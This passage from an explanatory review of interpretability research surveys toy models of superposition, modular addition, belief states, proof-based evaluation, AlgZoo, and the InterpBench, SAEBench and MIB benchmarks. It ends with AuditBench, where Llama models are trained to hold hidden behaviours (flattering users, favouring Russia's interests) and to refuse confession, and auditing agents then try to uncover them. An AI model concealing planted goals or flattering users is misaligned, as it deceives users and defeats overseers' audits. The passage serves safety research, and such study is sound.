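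VPD is clearly a different method, and so is the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the lens in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how much each output changes for a small change in each input. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. It identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, whereas an SAE selects them because a few at a time can rebuild the activation.

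Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations, which they call the J-space, resemble the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting adjusting one's posture, which happens automatically, with planning where to shop, which a person can describe and control. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not a fully independent check. A tutorial, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

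For finding features, the limits of the J-space matter more than the analogy with the brain. Most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, so the lens cannot provide a full list of features. Averaging may hide other features, since a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the rest has an average effect of zero. The lens seems best suited to finding what a model could report but doesn't, and it might never show a circuit for word order.

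Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is also a good case for continuing to improve SAEs. Incremental changes might resolve the problems on its list, or researchers might find applications where those problems don't matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark conclude from their study of the errors that there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

The weekday circles are also evidence in favour of SAEs, which found a more robust representation than a direct probe did. Engels, Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of finding the circle in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. One fitted a probe directly to the activations, and the other used the plane from the grouped units of an SAE trained without weekday labels. The direct probe was slightly better at changing the model's answers in layer 8. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting them, the direct probe had almost no effect,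 while the SAE plane worked nearly as well as the direct probe had in layer 8.

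## Toy models: explaining a phenomenon or fully reverse engineering a small network

Researchers who build a toy model often create its training data too, so they know which features the data contain before they look for them in the activations. Open Philanthropy invited two kinds of project on toy models and set one condition for each.

Some projects would explain a phenomenon inside LLMs that researchers don't yet understand. Applicants had to name the phenomenon and explain clearly why it matters. A plan to study the geometry of small transformers in general would not have qualified, but applicants could have proposed to find out what kinds of data cause feature splitting, which matters because it makes it hard to tell when a dictionary is complete.

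Other projects would fully reverse engineer a small network, which means working out every step it takes from input to output. The network had to be tractable, but understanding it also had to teach researchers something new about how networks compute. A network with two weights would teach them almost nothing, while GPT-2 would teach them a lot but is far too large for anyone to fully reverse engineer.

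Open Philanthropy preferred projects with some connection to LLMs. If researchers explained a phenomenon in a toy model, it wanted them to eventually apply the insight to LLMs. A reverse-engineered network only had to be related to LLMs in some way.

### Superposition

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small networks to study one explanation, called superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

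Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the data contain four features, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network represents them with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the four dot products are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reading is correct. The reading is also correct if the first and third features occur together, because the activation is then (1, 1). But if the first and second occur together, they cancel to (0, 0) and neither feature can be read.

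If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, each opposed pair cancels with probability *p*², producing two errors. The expected error for two pairs is therefore 4*p*². A network that kept two features and ignored the other two would have an expected error of 2*p*. The two errors are equal at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 from ignoring two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same comparison for one pair in one dimension, 2*p*² against *p*, and shows that without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

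Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network put the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is present, its neighbours score cos 72° = 0.31 although they are absent, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Higher-dimensional spaces have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension.

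This toy model has had a large influence on work with real models, because superposition is the reason for giving a sparse autoencoder more units than the activation has dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model with up to 1,000 features to study the regular fall in error as large models grow. It varies the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about their own result, writing that superposition clearly happens in some networks but that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

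### Computing in superposition

Storing many features is easier than computing with them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of problems, computing *m* output features takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need at least a few thousand neurons. The number of features a network can compute therefore grows, at most, slightly more slowly than the square of its number of neurons, whereas the number it can store can grow exponentially.

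It is less clear whether training produces such computations. In early 2025, Braun and colleagues, including Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the call, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time. Computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

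Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun's network also carried its inputs directly to the output through a random embedding. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to changing the training target from ReLU(*x*) to

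*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* mixes the inputs. When they set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. When they made *M* larger, its advantage grew, up to a point. They also took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without, and its loss went straight back to that of the simple strategy.

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both the original network and this criticism, then helped find a version that works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors total 1 for the first strategy and 1.28 for the second, so ignoring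 one feature gives a lower loss. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.82, so computing both features imperfectly gives a lower loss.

With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had a similar effect. They then reverse engineered most of the solution. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, which serves as its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto another's codeword, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. A network rebuilt from the codewords and three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the original loss. Gibson, working on a related task at the same time, also found a trained network that uses such codes.

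The result shows that ordinary training can produce computation in superposition, but only with a loss that penalizes large errors heavily. Developers train language models with yet another loss and a different kind of output, so evidence about LLMs has to come from studying them directly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a first attempt, in which the same two researchers disturbed the activations of large models and reported signs of error correction specific to individual features. Some theories of computation in superposition predict such a mechanism, because shared neurons create noise that the network has to remove.

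*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies a harder task, computing the logical AND of every pair of inputs. One hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs, so training strongly favors reusing neurons. The solutions it describes are dense circuits, so the tidy codewords may not be typical of all tasks.

### The call's open questions

Open Philanthropy hoped someone would build equally useful toy models of several phenomena, including feature splitting and the circles and other shapes that features form. The loss of a sparse autoencoder explains part of this, but Open Philanthropy wanted to know which properties of the data are responsible. A researcher could generate texts about invented animals, vary how often the breeds of one species appear in similar contexts, and see when a network trained on the texts represents the breeds as a cluster, a line or separate directions.

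Open Philanthropy also asked how networks represent data with a hierarchical or causal structure. For example, a researcher could generate data in which rain causes both wet streets and traffic jams, train a network on it and look for that causal structure in the network. Open Philanthropy asked whether it might be easier to recover the causes from the network than from the data directly. If so, interpretability would be useful to people who want to understand the data rather than the network.

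A third concerned in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns something new or only recognises which of its training tasks the examples come from. In a toy model, the researcher controls the training tasks. She could train a network on 100 numerical rules and then prompt it with examples of a new one. If the network applies the nearest old rule, it is only recognising a training task, but if it gets the new rule right, it may be learning, and she can look for the procedure in its weights.

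Open Philanthropy also wanted to know how second-order circuits, which depend on other circuits, form during training. A component that uses the output of an induction head is useless until the induction head works, yet each training step adjusts all the weights slightly, based only on the current loss. A toy model is small enough for researchers to save it at many points in training and see which part appeared first.

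### The modular addition network

The best-known example of full reverse engineering is a network that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

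They found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. For an input *a*, it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It does the same for *b* and combines the two with the school formulas

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

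For each possible answer *c*, it then computes

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This equals 1, its maximum, when *c* is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need to divide by 113, because 126 and 13 fall on the same point on the circle.

One circle would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

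Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They found that activations throughout the network rise and fall periodically as the inputs change. The matrix that turns the last neurons into answers consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. The formulas account for at least 93% of the variation along each of these directions. Simple combinations of sines and cosines from a single circle also fit most individual neurons.

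The strongest evidence comes from changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When the researchers replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosines, a cleaner version of the same algorithm, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This understanding also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed smoothly before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network had been building the circles gradually alongside its memorised answers, and the jump came only when weight decay removed those answers.

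Such measures might one day warn developers that a model is about to acquire an ability. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nobody could have used these particular measures to predict the jump without already knowing what the network would learn.

### Belief states: a representation without a mechanism

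Open Philanthropy wanted more networks understood this well, including ones that implement simple automata or logical circuits, and tiny language models with simplified designs. It also suggested finishing the work in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024).

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from machines with hidden states. One of their examples is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle stands starts with a probability of ⅓ for each position. If the first digit is 0, it is either the fixed 0 or a random digit that happened to be 0, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. If the next digit is 1, only the first possibility remains, and the observer knows that a random digit comes next. The probabilities at each point are the observer's belief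 state. To update it, one multiplies the current probabilities *η* by a matrix *T* for the digit just seen and rescales:

*η*′ = *ηT* / (the sum of the entries of *ηT*)

For another machine, with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct probabilities, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. This also happened when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre, so the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

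In a third machine, several belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. The network represented these states differently, although the researchers had trained it only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) but only loosely matched those between next-symbol predictions (*R*² = 0.31). Here the belief states were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them.

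These experiments show what information the network holds, with far better controls than most probing experiments. But as Open Philanthropy pointed out, they don't explain how the network performs the update. A full account would identify the attention heads and neurons that do the multiplication and rescaling, as Nanda and colleagues did for the trigonometric formulas.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

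Researchers can disagree about when they have fully understood a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes that they test their understanding by using it to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. The better they understand the network, the shorter the proof can be.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The paper presents 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to differing degrees. A proof must assume the worst possible behavior from any part of the network it doesn't explain.

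The table compares three strategies. Unexplained dimensions measure how much of the network's behaviour the proof leaves open.

| Strategy | Operations needed | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Split the network into its three paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

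Splitting the network makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The full explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because it leaves out small irregularities that the proof must treat as harmful. A vague explanation therefore can't produce both a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. With one crude way of handling the irregularities, the guarantee fell to about 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% expected from guessing.

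Gross and colleagues call these irregularities structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle. Suppose a network has 100 such errors of 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10 in case they all have the same sign. In a large network with many layers, the worst-case total could make every short proof useless even if the explanation is good.

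*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations of any kind and cites two follow-up papers. But the original evidence came from transformers with one attention head and no other neurons, trained on a very simple task. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test the link between understanding and proof length on newly reverse-engineered networks, where the link might be weaker.

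### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has a similar test that avoids the worst-case assumption. Researchers must estimate a network's accuracy from its structure, but they don't have to guarantee the estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks for this test, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

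ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with the error from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of compute. It also uses surprise accounting, which counts the bits of unexplained coincidence that remain in an explanation. An explanation is complete if it leaves no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC's explanation uses 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the parameters and four comparisons between coefficients, each counted as one bit. It also needs two pairs of coefficients to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds about 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about how much training had to get right, so ARC considers the network understood. ARC's estimate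 of the error rate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers one at a time. It finds the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Several compute the largest number so far with one particular number left out. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this principle to build its own network, which has 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to its design or turn its partial account into a good estimate. ARC has challenged other researchers to match random sampling on this network, and says that success on most of the larger networks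 would be a major breakthrough.

### Overfitting and transfer

Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to worry that researchers were overfitting to modular addition. Anyone testing a new method on a network trained for that task knows to look for circles, and can adjust the method until it finds them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other group operations, notes that the Fourier transforms in the original account are specific to modular addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that even for modular addition, some transformers use a "Clock" algorithm and others an unfamiliar one called "Pizza". Researchers were still publishing on the task in 2025, as in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

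Testing methods on a wider variety of toy models should help, because a method that works on modular addition, belief states and the AlgZoo networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them. Networks in which researchers plant a known algorithm also add variety, although the researchers, not training, determine that algorithm.

Studying a variety of small networks doesn't guarantee that the findings apply to large ones. The designer of a toy model decides what the features are, how often they occur and what counts as an error, and these choices can greatly affect the results. In the compressed computation work, an unnoticed term in the target made one network only appear to compute in superposition, while changing an exponent in the loss produced a network that does seem to compute that way.

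Some findings from toy models have carried over to language models. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B calculate with weekdays and months using circular representations that closely resemble those in the modular addition network. Someone who knew the toy model would have known what to look for, though the resemblance doesn't show that the language models use the same trigonometric formulas.

ARC has a different reason for studying tiny networks. LLMs can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand an LLM completely must first be able to understand these networks. Failure to explain a 432-parameter network is therefore evidence against that goal, whether or not findings from small networks transfer to larger ones. It is weaker evidence against partial explanations, which might still be good enough to monitor or steer a model. Very small networks may also be unusually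 hard to interpret for their size. ARC's tidy solution needed 22 neurons, but the trained network had only 16, so its solution had to be more compressed. A larger network might have had room for the tidy one.

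## Interpretability benchmarks: setting tasks that a good method should solve

Researchers who propose a new interpretability method usually test it on a task and a measure that they chose themselves, so it is hard to tell how much better it is than the previous one. They also disagree about what evidence would show that a network performs a particular computation. Open Philanthropy thought these problems had long slowed the field. Similar disputes in research on AI capabilities had led to standard benchmarks, which measure everyone's progress in the same way and give researchers a target. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund similar benchmarks for interpretability, with tasks that a method should be able to solve if it reveals what happens inside a model.

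Applicants could argue for an intermediate goal on theoretical or practical grounds and turn it into a test, or they could build networks that carry out a known algorithm and test whether methods recover it. Researchers know the right answer when they plant the algorithm themselves, but the network may be unlike a real one. Testing on ordinary language models avoids that problem, but the right answer is usually unknown. The area had no eligibility criterion, and its nice-to-have criteria applied only to benchmarks with planted algorithms.

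### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Open Philanthropy's example of a benchmark with planted algorithms was *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a task. In 85 of the transformers, the circuit implements a short program. In the last, it is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2. The GPT-2 circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

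A tool called Tracr can translate such programs directly into weights, but the networks it produces look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Tracr's networks as a reference and trained new ones to follow the same steps. Suppose the algorithm takes three numbers, adds the first two, then adds the third (an invented example). The training works as follows:

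1. The researchers assign each step to a component. One attention head in the first layer must compute the first sum, and one component in the second layer must add the third number. The other components have no assigned step.
2. They train the network to give correct answers. For the input (1, 2, 5), it should answer 8.
3. They run the network on another input, (4, 3, 6), and copy the output of the head assigned to the first sum into the run on (1, 2, 5). In the algorithm, this changes the first sum from 3 to 7 and the answer from 8 to 12. Training penalises the network for any answer other than 12.
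4. They make the same kind of swap with a component that has no assigned step. The answer should still be 8, and training penalises any change.

An earlier method used the first three steps. Gupta and colleagues added the fourth because a network can pass the third while components outside the circuit still help compute the answer. This often happened when they left the fourth step out. With it included, they trained the main networks until the networks passed every swap on the validation data.

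A component could still pass the fourth test by producing the same output for every input, because replacing that output with an identical one changes nothing. This may explain why setting unassigned components to zero did affect the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this result could mean their circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

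Researchers score a method by comparing the connections it reports with the planted ones. Suppose the circuit has 10 connections and the method reports 12, of which 8 are correct. Its precision, the share of reported connections that are correct, is 8/12 = 67%. Its recall, the share of true connections that it finds, is 8/10 = 80%. With a looser threshold, it might report 30 connections, including all 10 true ones, which would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 33%. To avoid relying on one threshold, Gupta and colleagues measured the probability that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one, which is 0.5 for a method that ranks connections at random.

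A comparison of five methods on 16 networks found that ACDC, which cuts connections and keeps those that matter to the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection, did poorly, but a more accurate version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

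How the networks were trained may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the planted networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. Such small gradients would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary models. This also weakens the argument that a method that can't recover a circuit here will not give faithful results on a large language model.

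### Realistic structure and realistic algorithms

InterpBench gives each step of the algorithm its own component, which matches the assumptions of methods that researchers already use. A method that treats each head as a unit can therefore get a perfect score, and a method that can separate two computations within one head gains no advantage. In real networks, a single head may take part in several computations, and one computation may be spread over many heads.

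Open Philanthropy therefore preferred benchmarks that restrict the network as little as possible. In the addition example, researchers could require the network to compute the first sum without specifying where or in what form. Training might then spread the sum over three heads or store it on a circle, and a method would have to discover this. Gupta and colleagues suggest the smaller change of assigning steps to subspaces of the activations instead of whole heads. Giving the network more freedom makes the benchmark harder to grade, because researchers who don't decide where the sum goes have to find it themselves before they can check anyone else's answer.

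Open Philanthropy also preferred realistic algorithms. Nobody knows exactly which algorithms language models use, but they clearly run many at once, whereas each InterpBench network runs only one. Open Philanthropy suggested training one network to implement many algorithms. A network with only a few attention heads that had to add numbers, copy names and sort letters might have to share components among the tasks. Researchers could also use such a network to test sparse autoencoders, which Gupta and colleagues left out because their networks have too few features.

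### SAEBench: eight tests for autoencoders

The two best-known benchmarks built around an intermediate goal appeared in March and April 2025, soon after the call opened, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is built around the goal that an autoencoder should separate a model's concepts into units that people can understand and use. The researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on two language models and tested them in eight ways. The last column shows where the Matryoshka design did best on the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, at the usual numbers of active units. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, the smallest of which must rebuild the activation on its own, so the autoencoder learns general concepts as well as specific ones.

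| Metric | What the test involves | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text | No |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a unit, then predict where it is active | No |
| Unlearning | Suppress units to remove biology knowledge but keep other knowledge | No |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts, for example by profession, from one or a few units | Yes |
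| Feature absorption | Check whether a unit for "starts with S" fails on some words that start with S | Yes |
| RAVEL | Make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal | Remove gender from a classifier that should predict only profession | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the units for one class without harming classifiers for other classes | Yes |

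Matryoshka autoencoders performed best on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some rivals. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity, which would have led them to overlook this design.

Larger dictionaries created the same problem. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved for every type of dictionary. But most types got worse at removing spurious correlations, and absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A developer who looked only at reconstruction and automated interpretability would have missed that the concepts were becoming harder to isolate.

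The ranking also depended on the language model. On Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had no advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues think that small models may not represent professions or demographic groups well enough for the test to work. They therefore based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which is reasonable but doesn't show how the methods would rank on a model a hundred times larger.

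Karvonen and colleagues included simpler methods, which beat autoencoders on several tasks. They kept those tasks to cover different aspects of quality. On sparse probing, autoencoders easily beat a weak baseline that could use only individual numbers from the activation. SAEBench is therefore a way to choose between autoencoders, but a high rank on it doesn't show that a developer should use one at all.

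### An audit of the scores

A year later, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing. He was also one of SAEBench's authors. He began by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so that any difference between the scores was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of these scores, the difference between two autoencoders, each scored once, has to exceed about

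2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

before one can be 95% confident that it is real. In one common setting of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094 and *s* was 0.021. A second autoencoder would therefore have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, before a single run could show that it was better. For the newer version of sparse probing, a difference of 0.008 on an average of 0.80 was enough.

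Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during their training. With 500 units switched off, scores on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal got worse as training continued. Taken at face value, these scores would mean an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, spurious correlation removal with many units switched off also tended to give worse scores to autoencoders that had recovered the features better. He concluded that researchers should stop using either measure to evaluate autoencoders.

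This removes two of the five tests that Matryoshka autoencoders won. Their other wins still count in their favour, although Chanin did not audit the absorption test, which he regards as a check for one specific fault. His results cast more doubt on using the measures to choose between similar designs. When he trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with three random seeds, a different version scored best for each seed on several measures. The measures broadly agreed on the ranking of autoencoders that differed a lot (an average correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of these four similar versions were almost independent (0.08).

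The most reliable measure was the newer version of sparse probing, though even it did poorly at distinguishing variants of the same design. This version uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study of probes instead of the original five, and it tunes each probe by cross-validation. Researchers could apply both improvements to other tests.

### Finding circuits and variables in ordinary models

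SAEBench accepts only autoencoders, whereas *MIB* ("Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark"; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is designed to compare different kinds of methods. Researchers had already closely studied two of its four tasks, simple arithmetic and the task about Mary and John. The other two, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, were much less familiar. Including them makes it harder to succeed with a method tailored to the usual examples, as does a private test set with names absent from the public data.

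In one part of the benchmark, methods have to find the circuit for a task. For four ordinary language models there is no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measured whether the reported circuit behaves like the whole model. They swap everything outside the circuit for its activations on a different input, one that would normally lead to another answer, and calculate

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

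where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the original answer and "nothing" means that they have swapped every component. Suppose the whole model prefers the right answer by 4, the fully swapped model prefers the other answer by 4, and the circuit prefers the right answer by 2. Then *f* = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues repeat this for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and average the distance between *f* and 1, so a score of zero is perfect. They also train their own network with a planted circuit, following InterpBench. The table gives results for the task about Mary and John.

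| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Attribution patching, estimated from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
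| Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across all tasks. Exact patching should in principle be more accurate, because it measures what the gradient methods only estimate. It won on GPT-2 but did much worse on Qwen and scored below random on the planted circuit. A researcher who had tested only GPT-2, the model most often used in earlier work, would have recommended the wrong method for Qwen. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

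Plain attribution patching did badly on Gupta and colleagues' networks but well on this planted circuit, where it scored slightly higher than the overall winner. A ranking of methods on one planted network may therefore not hold even on another planted network.

In the other part of the benchmark, methods have to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. The researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carried 1 with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method has found the right part, the model should answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

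Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns directions in the activation space from examples of the variable, generally did best. Mueller and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that selects individual neurons, a version of that method that selects autoencoder units, and a baseline that swaps the whole activation. When the variable was a city's continent, the average scores over all layers of Gemma-2-2B were 75% for DAS, 66% for neurons, 64% for autoencoder units and 48% for the whole activation. The autoencoder units did no better than the neurons even though both were selected with the same supervision, which is consistent with the units' poor results in AxBench's steering tests.

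DAS has an advantage in this test because it learns its directions by maximising the score that the benchmark uses. Mueller and colleagues regard it as an upper target for unsupervised methods. Results also depend on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. For the final answer on science questions, swapping the whole activation worked every time in the best layer, beating DAS, but only 63% to 68% of the time on average. A method can therefore score very well on such a variable without isolating anything within the activation.

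No method convincingly found the carried 1. In Gemma-2-2B, all the average scores were close to chance, and in Llama the best was 54%. Without already knowing how these models add numbers, researchers can't tell whether the methods failed or the models add without carrying.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a community competition based on the benchmark, methods with nonlinear components brought substantial improvements in finding variables. More flexible methods may find variables that linear ones miss, but, like powerful probes, they may do part of the computation themselves.

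### AuditBench: planting a behaviour

AuditBench directly tests whether a method helps someone discover a problem in a model, which is what safety researchers ultimately need to know. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They know what each model does wrong but not how its network produces the behaviour, so the benchmark can be used to check claims about the behaviour but not about the mechanism behind it.

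The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of good concealment or using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, questions the model, uses one extra tool and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every model and tool, and included a baseline agent that can only chat.

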